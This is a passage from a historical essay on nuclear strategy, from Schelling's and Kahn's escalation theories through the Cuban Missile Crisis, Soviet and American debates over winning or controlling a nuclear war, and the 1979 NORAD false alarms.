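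If the rival refuses, the government faces the same choice again. The risk it has already survived no longer affects the decision, so another 0.5% looks as acceptable as before. Over ten such steps, the probability of war is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. The expected loss from war alone is about 49, nearly five times the loss from conceding at the start.

The government's mistake is to keep assuming that the rival has a 50% chance of yielding at each step. If that were true, only about one crisis in 512 would reach a tenth step. After nine refusals, the rival probably will not yield at this level of risk. If its chance of yielding has fallen to 10%, the acceptable risk for the next step is only about 0.1%.

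The rival can make the same calculation. If it has the same amounts at stake and expects the government to concede in the end, Schelling's formula implies that it will yield only to a risk of war above 1%. A step carrying a 0.5% risk would persuade only a rival that cared less about the dispute or feared war more. The government usually cannot tell which kind of rival it faces, and this uncertainty makes brinkmanship a contest over which side will tolerate more risk.

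### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, an American strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, believed that leaders could control more of the process. According to Prospect, he wrote in 1960 as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, but by 1965 the Cuban Missile Crisis had suggested that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. In *On Escalation*, published that year, he described a 44-rung ladder of escalation. It starts with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends with what The Harvard Crimson (1965) describes as "spasm war", in which a state fires its whole arsenal to cause as much destruction as possible.

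Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. States cross them, in ascending order, when they turn diplomatic manoeuvring into a real crisis, make nuclear war seem possible, use a nuclear weapon, attack a superpower's homeland, begin large-scale war against the forces there, and attack cities. Like Schelling's limits, each threshold marks a change that both sides can recognise. Kahn offered the ladder as an aid to understanding and warned against using it as a rigid template (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). He also compared escalation to a lift in a department store with seven floors, each offering its own range of options (Baloogan Campaign Wiki, *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*).

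In Kahn's terms, a side has escalation dominance if it has a marked advantage on part of the escalation ladder. The advantage depends on the forces each side can use at that level and on what both expect to happen if either moves the conflict to another level. An army that is losing a conventional battle can threaten to use nuclear weapons, but the threat is weak if the enemy would win the nuclear battle too. The advantage matters less near the top of the ladder, where a lead in accurate missiles helps little if the loser can still destroy the winner's cities.

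Kahn and Schelling agreed that a government sometimes has to take risks. The New York Review of Books quotes Kahn's warning that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm "is likely to get a very bad bargain". But he and Schelling differed over the main danger. In *On Escalation*, Kahn considered annihilation by accident unlikely but thought that nations might choose to climb the escalation ladder to extinction, with leaders having options and decisions to make at every rung. Schelling thought a war might begin between decisions, without anyone choosing it. More options can help leaders avoid the deliberate escalation Kahn feared, but they do little to prevent a war nobody chooses, and a government that trusts its options may run a greater risk of one.

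Critics say both men expected too much rationality from leaders. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that Cold War writing on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, and that people might rarely choose rationally once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that leaders underestimate accidents because of two biases: they overrate their own control over events, and they think their adversaries are more centralised and disciplined than they really are. The second bias is a particular problem for Schelling's theory, because a government that mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack may retaliate when it should be trying to de-escalate.

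### What Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled

In 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to protect Fidel Castro's government and partly to offset the large American lead in long-range weapons. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the sites and invading the island. On 22 October, as The Past recounts, Kennedy instead announced a "quarantine", a naval blockade to stop offensive weapons from reaching Cuba.

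The blockade of Cuba put pressure on Khrushchev by creating a danger of clashes at sea and leaving time for further escalation, but it could not remove the missiles already on the island. Both leaders then tried to limit that danger. Khrushchev turned back the ships carrying weapons and told his commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. Kennedy, who had read Tuchman's account of 1914 and did not want to repeat those events, let some ships through and kept putting off an attack.

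Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he believed this at the time, he is hard to defend under Clausewitz's rule that the sacrifices of war should not exceed the value of its object, since hardly any object is worth a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. He might have answered that giving way would have encouraged Khrushchev to move against Berlin, with a greater risk of war later. That would make conceding more dangerous, but it would have to be enormously more dangerous to justify the risk he took.

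### What they did not control

On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, their standard armament on alert, so nuclear weapons were flown towards Soviet airspace without Kennedy having decided to send them. The next day, Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a bomber.

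Also on the 27th, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had given the order without permission from Moscow. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought Khrushchev had escalated deliberately, and they had agreed four days earlier to bomb an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down. Kennedy still controlled the American response, and he held off on the strike.

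Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what was happening on the Soviet submarine B-59. It was one of four diesel submarines that had left the Kola peninsula on 1 October, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. American ships hunting it dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed this procedure, and Washington had issued a notice explaining it, but the Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

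B-59 came up that night to charge its batteries. In a 1997 talk published by the National Security Archive (2022), Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was on board, described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. According to Ketov, he ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov realised that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

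Other versions are more dramatic. The National Interest's *Exposed* says that Arkhipov was entitled to a say in any launch and cites accounts in which he argued with Savitsky at length before the submarine surfaced. A George Mason University article says Savitsky gave the order at 5 p.m. and calls luck indispensable to the peaceful outcome.

The evidence for all these versions is weak. Savitsky had died by the time the story came out, and neither Ketov nor the B-59 crew members who later described the order were on the conning tower. Arkhipov was there, but in his talk he avoided the question of nuclear use and said only that a captain in Savitsky's position could have dived and fired. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59, though the commanders had good reason to hide one. It is fairly clear that a captain with a nuclear torpedo was harassed enough to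 think that a war had started, but nobody has shown that he was close to firing it.

### The bargain

In a private letter on 26 October, Khrushchev suggested that he would remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next day, in a public message, he also demanded that the United States withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove the Jupiters within months, as long as Moscow kept this secret. He also warned that time was running out. On 28 October, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The United States had removed the Jupiters by the following April.

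Schelling's theory explains much of this. Both leaders feared that they were losing control of events, and the shootdown over Cuba made both more anxious to settle. The theory fits B-59 less well, because brinkmanship requires a risk that the other side can recognise, and Kennedy did not know about the submarine's nuclear torpedo. The torpedo made war more likely without giving either side any bargaining power. Kahn's approach offers another explanation for the outcome, because the United States had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba and many more long-range nuclear weapons. We cannot tell from one crisis how much each of these factors mattered.

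The outcome also depended on making it easier to concede. Khrushchev could say that he had saved Cuba from invasion, and Kennedy could give up the Jupiters without appearing to abandon an ally under threat. In the invented example the loss from conceding stays at 10, but in October 1962 the two governments reduced it for each other. Because Washington kept the Turkish part of the deal secret, many Americans believed for years that Khrushchev had backed down only because Kennedy stood firm. A later president who learned that lesson would overestimate a rival's chance of yielding and accept more risk than the history justifies.

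## The dispute over whether a nuclear war could be won or stopped, 1965–1985

In 1965, Soviet officers argued in print about whether a country could gain anything from a nuclear war, a question the Cuban missile crisis had left unsettled. In May, Major General Nikolai Talensky wrote in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* that it was a dangerous illusion to think thermonuclear war could still be an instrument of politics. He argued that nobody could use nuclear weapons for political ends and survive. In September, Lieutenant Colonel Yevgeny Rybkin criticised him by name in *Communist of the Armed Forces*, a journal for the army's political officers. Rybkin argued that a nuclear war, like other wars, would be a continuation of policy in both its origin and its nature.

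### Caused by policy, useful to policy

Talensky had begun making his case while Khrushchev was in power. TIME's *Russia Don't Shoot* quotes an earlier article in which he put the losses from a nuclear war at 500 to 600 million people or more. He called such a war suicide for the aggressor, because the victim could still strike back, and concluded that "War as an instrument of policy is becoming outdated". Arguments like this were of some use to Khrushchev, who wanted a smaller army and more missiles. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, which left Talensky more exposed.

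Marxist doctrine was also against him. Lenin had copied out passages of Clausewitz in 1915 and adopted the formula that war continues policy, adding that the policy always belongs to a particular class. The *Extract from official 1962 Russian Military Strategy* (1962), from the Soviet army's standard manual, quotes Western writers who thought nuclear weapons had ended war's usefulness to politics, among them the former Nazi general Lothar Rendulic, and rejects their views. Agreeing with them would have been awkward for officers who taught that socialism was bound to triumph. In 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had said that a new world war would destroy civilisation, and his rivals had made him retract it.

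Only one of Rybkin's two claims contradicts Talensky. Talensky could have accepted the other, that a nuclear war would grow out of the policies of the states that fought it, since the missiles and the crisis would both have resulted from some state's policy. But a war can grow out of a state's policies and still ruin that state. Its usefulness depends on what those policies have gained once it is over.

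Rybkin also claimed that victory might be possible. He argued that the outcome would depend on the balance of forces and on preparation, and that new weapons might be able to parry a nuclear attack. He added that an army convinced in advance that it could not win would become fatalistic. This may be a good reason for officers to avoid telling their troops that victory is impossible, but it is not evidence for his claim about victory. His point about new weapons was more serious, though neither country had such a defence in 1965.

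The CIA's *Soviet Military Thought on Future War*, a study of the debate since 1960, described publicly expressed Soviet military thinking about a general war as fluid. Soviet political leaders eventually adopted Talensky's position in public. Leonid Brezhnev said in 1981 that only someone who had decided to commit suicide would start a nuclear war in the hope of winning it.

Many Americans doubted that Soviet leaders believed this. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze warned in January 1976 that Moscow did not regard nuclear war as unthinkable, and cited its careful civil defence planning as evidence. Later that year Team B, outside experts invited by the CIA to review its estimates, went further and claimed that the Soviet Union had a strategy for winning a limited nuclear war, the New York Review of Books reports. Civil defence and war plans are weak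 evidence for these claims. A government that expects only ruin from a nuclear war still has reason to build shelters and plan how to fight, because it cannot be sure of preventing one.

### Rapoport and Brodie on what Clausewitz was good for

Western writers had a similar argument over whether Clausewitz was part of the problem. In 1968 Anatol Rapoport, a Russian-born American mathematician and game theorist, wrote a long introduction to a Penguin abridgement of *On War*. He distinguished three philosophies of war. In the political philosophy, war is a rational instrument of the state, rather like a game of strategy. In the eschatological philosophy, it is a struggle that will bring history to its proper end, as some revolutionaries and crusaders have believed. In the cataclysmic philosophy, it is a disaster that befalls people, like a fire or an epidemic.

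Rapoport criticized a group he called the neo-Clausewitzians, including Herman Kahn, who had mapped nuclear escalation as a ladder. He thought they still saw states as Clausewitz had, as single players with clear interests, and applied this picture to weapons that no interest could justify using. In his view, calculating how to fight a nuclear war made it look like an acceptable choice. He argued that someone who saw nuclear war as an epidemic would try to prevent it and have no reason to ask how to win.

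Part of this criticism does not apply to Clausewitz, who held that a war's sacrifices should not exceed the value of its political aim, a rule that excludes a war that destroys the state it is meant to serve. Rapoport's objection to treating the state as a single rational player is harder to answer, because Clausewitz did assume that policy represents the interests of the whole community. Strategists who borrowed this assumption had little to say about governments in which officials, officers and frightened leaders want different things.

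Bernard Brodie, who had written in 1946 that armed forces must now exist to avert wars, drew the opposite lesson from the same text. *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (Zellen, 2015) describes his lifelong effort to reconcile Clausewitz with the nuclear age. Brodie opened his 1973 book *War and Politics* with Marshal Ferdinand Foch's question, "What is it all about?" He thought American leaders had failed to keep asking this in Vietnam, where they had fought on for an aim that did not justify the sacrifice. He applied the same test to nuclear weapons and concluded that they were useful only as long as nobody fired them.

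Brodie and Rapoport agreed that a nuclear war between the superpowers would serve no purpose. Brodie thought this followed from Clausewitz's principle that war must serve policy, while Rapoport thought that treating war as an instrument of policy made governments more likely to start one. Both could be right, because a government can accept a sound principle, overrate its ability to apply it, and start a war as a result.

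### The case for a theory of victory

The strategist Colin Gray thought that Brodie's position left the United States with nothing to do if deterrence failed. He and Keith Payne, his colleague at Kahn's Hudson Institute, argued in *Victory is Possible* (*Foreign Policy*, 1980) that the country needed a theory of victory, an account of how a nuclear war would end and what political result it would bring.

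Gray and Payne's argument started from America's promises to its allies. The United States was committed to using nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army was overrunning West Germany. Like earlier threats over Berlin, this promise was hard for Moscow to believe if any nuclear war would destroy the United States. Gray and Payne thought it would be believable only if the United States had some chance of surviving and winning.

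Gray and Payne proposed to win a nuclear war by destroying the political authority of the Soviet state. American forces would attack the leadership, the security police and the communications Moscow used to run the country. They would also carry out counterforce attacks, aimed at Soviet weapons and their command system rather than at cities, so that fewer warheads could reach America. Civil, missile and air defences would reduce the damage from the rest. Gray and Payne thought these measures together could hold American casualties to about 20 million.

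That was roughly one American in eleven. The Soviet Union had survived a loss on that scale in the Second World War, but those deaths were spread over four years, and it had factories beyond the reach of German bombers and supplies from its allies. A nuclear war could kill as many people within days and wreck the hospitals, ports and power stations that the survivors would need.

The figure of 20 million also assumed defences that did not exist. The United States had shut its only missile defence site in 1976. President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to find something better, but three years later it was still research that might allow a decision in the early 1990s on whether to begin full engineering development (Payne 1986). Even a good defence would not have been enough. If the Soviet Union had launched 5,000 warheads and the United States had stopped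 95% of them, the remaining 250 could still have hit every large American city several times.

This kind of victory would also remove the people who could agree to end the war. If American missiles killed the Soviet leaders or cut them off from their forces, nobody could order the surviving submarines to hold their fire. Leaders who expected to be killed would also have less reason to spare American cities. Gray and Payne could answer that the best way to deter Soviet leaders was to threaten their own power, which they valued most. That is a reasonable argument about threats made before a war, but it does little to explain how the war would stop.

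These ideas had some support in the government. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency sponsored Gray's *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (1981), a report he wrote for the Hudson Institute.

### Jervis and the nuclear revolution

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the fullest reply in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Before nuclear weapons, a country protected its people by defeating the enemy's forces. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, even the stronger side can no longer protect its people this way. Jervis argued that strategists were treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones when they went on comparing forces as if the stronger side would win.

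He also thought Gray and Payne had misunderstood what makes a threat work. The United States had to make Soviet leaders fear that invading Western Europe might lead to nuclear war, but it did not have to persuade them that it could win one. They had good reason to fear such a war whatever the exact balance of missiles. This was Schelling's argument about shared risk, and it has the same drawback, which is that nobody can promise the risk will stay small.

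According to Milne (2017), nuclear rivals can either accept that each will remain vulnerable and maintain only the forces they need to retaliate, or look for capabilities that would make a nuclear war more tolerable. Jervis thought no American policy could change this vulnerability. Gray and Payne thought the United States had tolerated it and could reduce it through effort and money.

On the evidence of the 1980s, Jervis had the better case. To protect itself from Soviet retaliation, the United States would have had to destroy or intercept nearly every Soviet warhead at the first attempt, while the Soviets could build more or hide the ones they had. But Jervis left part of Gray's question unanswered. If a nuclear war began despite efforts to prevent it, a president would still want a better option than destroying the Soviet Union and waiting for it to retaliate.

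### What limited options required

American officials had been trying to give presidents such a choice since the early 1960s. In January 1974 Richard Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which told the armed forces to prepare limited nuclear attacks alongside the very large ones in the existing war plan. If deterrence failed, the United States was to seek an early end to the war, on acceptable terms and at the lowest feasible level of conflict. American forces would spare some targets the enemy valued, as hostages, and would control the pace of their attacks to give enemy leaders a chance to reconsider. Kissinger, who had recommended pauses for calculation in his 1957 book, was by then Nixon's national security adviser.

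Jimmy Carter's Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), of July 1980, planned for a nuclear war that might go on for some time. It called for forces held in reserve, new attack plans drawn up at short notice, and reconnaissance to find targets that had moved. It also put more emphasis on striking Soviet military forces and the system that commanded them. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, denied that the government thought it could win such a war. He said the aim was to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win one either.

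Suppose a US president wants to stop a Soviet offensive in Germany by launching nuclear strikes on ten Soviet airfields, without starting a wider nuclear war. He first needs an accurate report of what has happened, or he may be answering an attack that never took place. His order has to reach the right units, and the rest have to hold their fire. Soviet radar operators must be able to tell that only ten warheads are coming, not the first of a thousand. Soviet leaders have to survive, recognise the strike as limited and believe that the Americans will stop if they do. They also need to be able to communicate with Washington and with their own commanders, some of whom may already have lost troops to nuclear weapons.

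Winning or stopping a nuclear war would depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which governments order or withhold nuclear weapons. Until about 1980, officials seldom discussed NC3 in public. The physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, thought they began to do so because they believed command systems would never get proper attention otherwise (Carter 1985). By then, analysts had begun to describe alarming possibilities, including a Soviet attack that would "decapitate" the American command and leave it unable to retaliate.

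### Why Ball expected control to fail early

The most influential analysis was *Can nuclear war be controlled?*, a paper the Australian strategist Desmond Ball wrote for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Ball (1981) concluded that a nuclear war probably could not be controlled for long. LIN (1983) posted a condensation of the argument to an early computer mailing list on arms control (*ARMS-D Vol 1 #12*), with enough detail to follow Ball's reasoning.

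The president's fixed command posts were at least as vulnerable as missile silos, even under thick concrete. The hot line between Washington and Moscow ended in those posts, so an attack on the capital would also cut off the means of negotiating. Airborne command posts were harder to hit, but they depended on runways and depots that were easy targets. The aircraft also had little room for staff and computers. A president on board would have poorer information than usual and less time to use it.

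Satellites carried much of the intelligence and communications traffic, and their sensitive instruments were easy to overload. In 1975 natural gas flares temporarily blinded two American satellites. The Soviet Union had also tested a weapon that could attack satellites in low orbit. The ground stations that controlled the satellites were few, expensive and unprotected. Radio links needed large antennas that could be hardened only slightly, and ground bursts could cut buried cables.

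Nuclear explosions would also disrupt communications far from their targets. They can black out high-frequency radio, which the armed forces used for voice messages. A high-altitude explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a brief burst of radiation that sets up strong currents in long cables, antennas and the metal bodies of aircraft and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Most American equipment had no protection against this pulse, and engineers could not fully test the equipment's resistance to it because the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

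Some of this damage would occur even if the Soviet Union deliberately avoided attacking the command system. Ball thought the Soviets were more likely to attack it, as their doctrine recommended. According to LIN's summary, 2% of Soviet warheads would be enough to prevent a coordinated and measured American response.

Ball did not claim that a few explosions would prevent the United States from retaliating. A massive attack needs only one order to get through, while a limited one needs most of the system to work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a limited strike depends on six separate parts of the system, each with a 90% chance of working. The chance that all six work is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If an order for massive retaliation can go by any of three routes, each with a 50% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The real odds for a limited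 strike could be better or worse than 53%, because one explosion might disable several parts at once or none.

The weakness of the command system would also affect what leaders wanted to do. Heavy conventional losses would probably have occurred before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Some of the public would demand revenge and others an immediate end to the war. Military and civilian leaders might disagree, and officers might quietly obstruct orders they disliked. A president who expected to lose contact with his missiles within the hour would be under pressure to use them while he still could. That pressure would be strongest when he needed to pause to keep the war limited.

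The institute that published Ball held a similar view. *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, a newspaper report on the institute's annual survey, quotes its judgement that leaders were unlikely to have enough information for full control beyond 50 to 100 nuclear detonations. No one had any experience on which to base this figure, so it is best read as a rough guess, but it was a tiny fraction of the superpowers' arsenals and well below what some of the "limited" plans involved.

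Bracken (2024), a former colleague of Kahn's who worked on these problems, recalls that many American war games began with a Soviet salvo against Washington and high-altitude bursts over Nebraska, where Strategic Air Command had its headquarters. These strikes were meant to make the American response weaker and less coordinated. By the 1980s, he writes, it was clear that communications were the main weakness and that buying more weapons would do little to help.

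Others thought the danger of decapitation was exaggerated. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a study that counted 2,307 targets in the American command system and 1,580 in the nuclear forces. Aiming two warheads at each target would have taken nearly 8,000. The Soviet Union could have attacked every target, but not before American missiles had been fired on warning, bombers had taken off and submarines had gone on alert. The study concluded that massive retaliation was assured, even if delayed, because surviving parts of the force would direct themselves.

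This is a good reason to think deterrence would hold, since no Soviet leader could count on escaping retaliation. It also supports Ball's view of limited war, because if submarine and bomber crews had to direct themselves, the president would no longer decide what they attacked or when they stopped.

Governments could reduce some of these weaknesses, and the Reagan administration spent heavily to do so. Ball argued, however, that many of them came from physical limits, such as the size of an antenna or an aircraft's need to land. An attacker could also add warheads more cheaply than the defender could add command posts. He concluded that in practice a president could only retaliate on a large scale or not respond at all.

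The technical case that a nuclear war could not be controlled is strongest for a war of hundreds of explosions, or for one in which the Soviet Union attacked the command system from the start. It is weaker for one or two small weapons used at sea or on a battlefield, which might leave both capitals and the hot line untouched. The outcome would then depend mainly on how the other side interpreted the strike, which engineering analysis can do little to predict.

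### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon tested some of these ideas on people in a war game called Proud Prophet. It took place mainly at the National War College in Washington, with about 200 players, many of them serving officers who used real war plans. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part in secret. According to a later book quoted in the blog post *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, Weinberger picked up a red telephone each day to discuss possible moves with Vessey, and Thomas Schelling created the scenarios.

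The best-known account of the result is in Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The American team followed the strategies of the day and turned to limited nuclear strikes when it was losing the conventional war. The American players expected the strikes to show resolve and persuade the Soviet team to accept a ceasefire. The Soviet team saw them as an attack on its country and answered with a huge salvo, and the Americans replied in kind. Bracken puts the toll at half a billion dead in the initial exchanges and at least as many more from radiation and starvation.

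Frank Jones (2026), writing in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, also gives the figure of 500 million and attributes the disaster to players who followed doctrine. He thinks commentators have paid too much attention to the outcome and too little to the misperceptions that led to it. The American team met one requirement of a limited war by keeping its strikes small, but the strikes failed because the Soviet team did not interpret this restraint as an offer to stop.

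It is unclear how reliable this evidence is. The Pentagon has released an after-action report with large parts blacked out, so outsiders cannot follow the moves in sequence or check the casualty figures. Most of the commonly repeated story depends on Bracken's account. According to a review of his book *The Second Nuclear Age* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, he tends to favour Kahn's strong defence over Schelling's mutual vulnerability. This makes his account more persuasive, because someone with Kahn's outlook had no obvious reason to invent a failure of limited options, although he was recalling the game almost thirty years later.

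Accounts also differ on what the players did. Bracken's passage describes one war that grew out of control. The book quoted in the blog post describes a range of scenarios, from small tactical strikes to attacks on the enemy leadership, with and without NATO's nuclear forces, and including an American first strike launched in complete calm. The game would be stronger evidence if all of these scenarios ended in catastrophe, but no one can confirm from the public record that they did.

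Even a complete record would describe a game in which Americans played the Soviet leaders. The players could not know how the Politburo would have interpreted a limited strike, and their own families were not at risk. Real fear might have made them more cautious, or quicker to fire. The game showed that experienced officials, using the plans they had, could fail to keep a nuclear war limited, but not how often that would happen.

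NATO's planners seem to have had similar doubts. *The 1983 War Scare* (Nate Jones, 2013) shows from declassified papers that in the script for that November's Able Archer exercise, Western nuclear strikes failed to stop the other side's advance.

### "Cannot be won and must never be fought"

Some writers credit Proud Prophet with turning Reagan away from nuclear war-fighting. It may have influenced Weinberger, but Reagan had said in a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. His view of Soviet fears changed later. After a Soviet false alarm and Able Archer in the autumn of 1983, he read intelligence suggesting that Moscow had really feared an attack. Documents that the National Security Archive (2013) posted show that he wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to discuss it with Soviet leaders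 in person.

Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. In a joint statement, they agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said they would try to prevent any war between them, nuclear or conventional, and would not seek military superiority. Gorbachev had now publicly endorsed Talensky's conclusion, which Rybkin had attacked twenty years earlier.

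At Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The first half of that sentence denies that such a war could have a political purpose, and the second is a rule for governments. Neither addresses how political leaders would direct a nuclear war if one started anyway. Reagan and Gorbachev did not give up any war plans at Geneva, and Reagan continued with missile defence.

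On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated the sentence in a joint statement. They added that, for as long as nuclear weapons exist, they should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. That addition explains much of the planning that continues in all five countries. To deter an attack, a government has to persuade others that it could and would respond, which requires weapons on alert, chosen targets and practised crews. Kipp's *From RYaN to Reykjavik* describes a large Russian exercise in May 2014, during the crisis over Ukraine, that was meant to show Russia could defend itself in a global thermonuclear war.

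However, several of the five states have limited nuclear options, which deterrence by massive retaliation would not need. French doctrine allows for a single nuclear warning shot to restore deterrence. Russia's published policy of 2020 aims to prevent a conflict from escalating and to end it on acceptable terms, language close to that of NSDM-242. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and plans for retaliation, while Britain is deliberately unclear about when it would use its own. The leaders' statement does not define "nuclear war", so a government can sign it and still believe that it could fire one or two weapons and stop there.

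American planners are also still looking for an acceptable ending. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) summarises a February 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The participants drew on a war game they had played, and the title uses the same phrase as Gray, "theory of victory". Such a theory may aim to defeat a local attack and persuade the attacker that using nuclear weapons would worsen its position, rather than to win a nuclear exchange. This aim is more modest than destroying the Soviet state, but it still requires a losing enemy to accept defeat and keep its nuclear forces under control.

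Armies also have to consider what their troops would do after a nuclear strike. In a War Room podcast (2026), Colonel Jeremiah Aeschleman, who teaches at the US Army War College, criticises exercises that end as soon as anyone uses a nuclear weapon. He wants staffs to understand that there is "life after the detonation" and to train for it. Such training is sensible even for a government that will never strike first, because an enemy might. But training soldiers to keep fighting after a nuclear explosion does not make it easier for their president to reach the enemy's leaders and agree on a ceasefire.

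## False alarms and automatic retaliation, 1979–1995

A political leader could also start a nuclear war because of a computer error. By the end of the 1970s, American war plans included an option to launch missiles before an incoming Soviet attack could destroy them in their silos. A president who chose that option would have no evidence of an attack except reports from sensors, computers and duty officers.

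### The minutes between a launch and a decision

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from a silo in the Soviet Union to the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) lists how much warning the American sensors could give. Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust gave 25 to 30 minutes. The main early-warning radars, which track the missile itself, gave about 15. A system from the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of a missile fired from a submarine off the coast.

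Several groups then had to assess the warning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the procedure. The sensors sent their data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado that watched for attacks. NORAD passed its analysis to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to command posts in the Pentagon and Maryland. When a signal looked suspicious, the duty officers at all four posts conferred. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces began to take precautions. Only a "missile attack conference" included the president.

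In 1979 the duty officers conferred 1,544 times about routine matters and 78 times about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The coded order would then go to the missile crews, who would need a few more minutes to check it and fire. This haste made sense only for weapons the attack might destroy. Submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days later, so a president who trusted them did not have to launch on warning.

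### Always and never

People who design and command nuclear weapons use the term "always/never" for the requirement that the weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never at any other time. Deterrence depends on the weapons working when ordered, since an enemy that expects them to fail has less to fear. Political direction also requires preventing any other use, because a government does not control a weapon that could go off by accident or that a rogue officer could fire.

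Most measures that help prevent an unauthorized or mistaken launch make it harder to guarantee retaliation, and vice versa. A lock that opens only with a code from the president stops a rogue officer, but it also stops retaliation if an attack kills everyone who has the code. Brodie's proposal to let a commander retaliate on his own authority would solve that problem, but it would also add someone who could start a war by mistake.

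Warning sensors involve the same trade-off. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, but not so sensitive that they swamped officers with irrelevant signals. Too many false alarms eventually weaken the "always" as well. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum to Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

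### Simulated missiles and a faulty chip

On 3 October 1979, a falling rocket body appeared on a radar in Oregon as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom later said the call had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

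A more alarming error followed on 9 November, when screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Software for testing NORAD's computers had put a simulated attack on the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, without him on board. The press heard that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce exactly what had gone wrong.

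Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Brown's explanation for the president. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the displays disagreed. NORAD's showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the satellites and radars, which also sent data directly to those officers, were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD's own assessment came after eight minutes.

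Accounts also differ on how far the alert spread. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. This is compatible with Brown's statement, since a crew can receive a warning without being ordered to act on it.

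Brown found the episode reassuring because people had overridden the computer. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors carried "a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, told colleagues that false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him. The American reply nevertheless called Brezhnev's complaint inaccurate and unacceptable.

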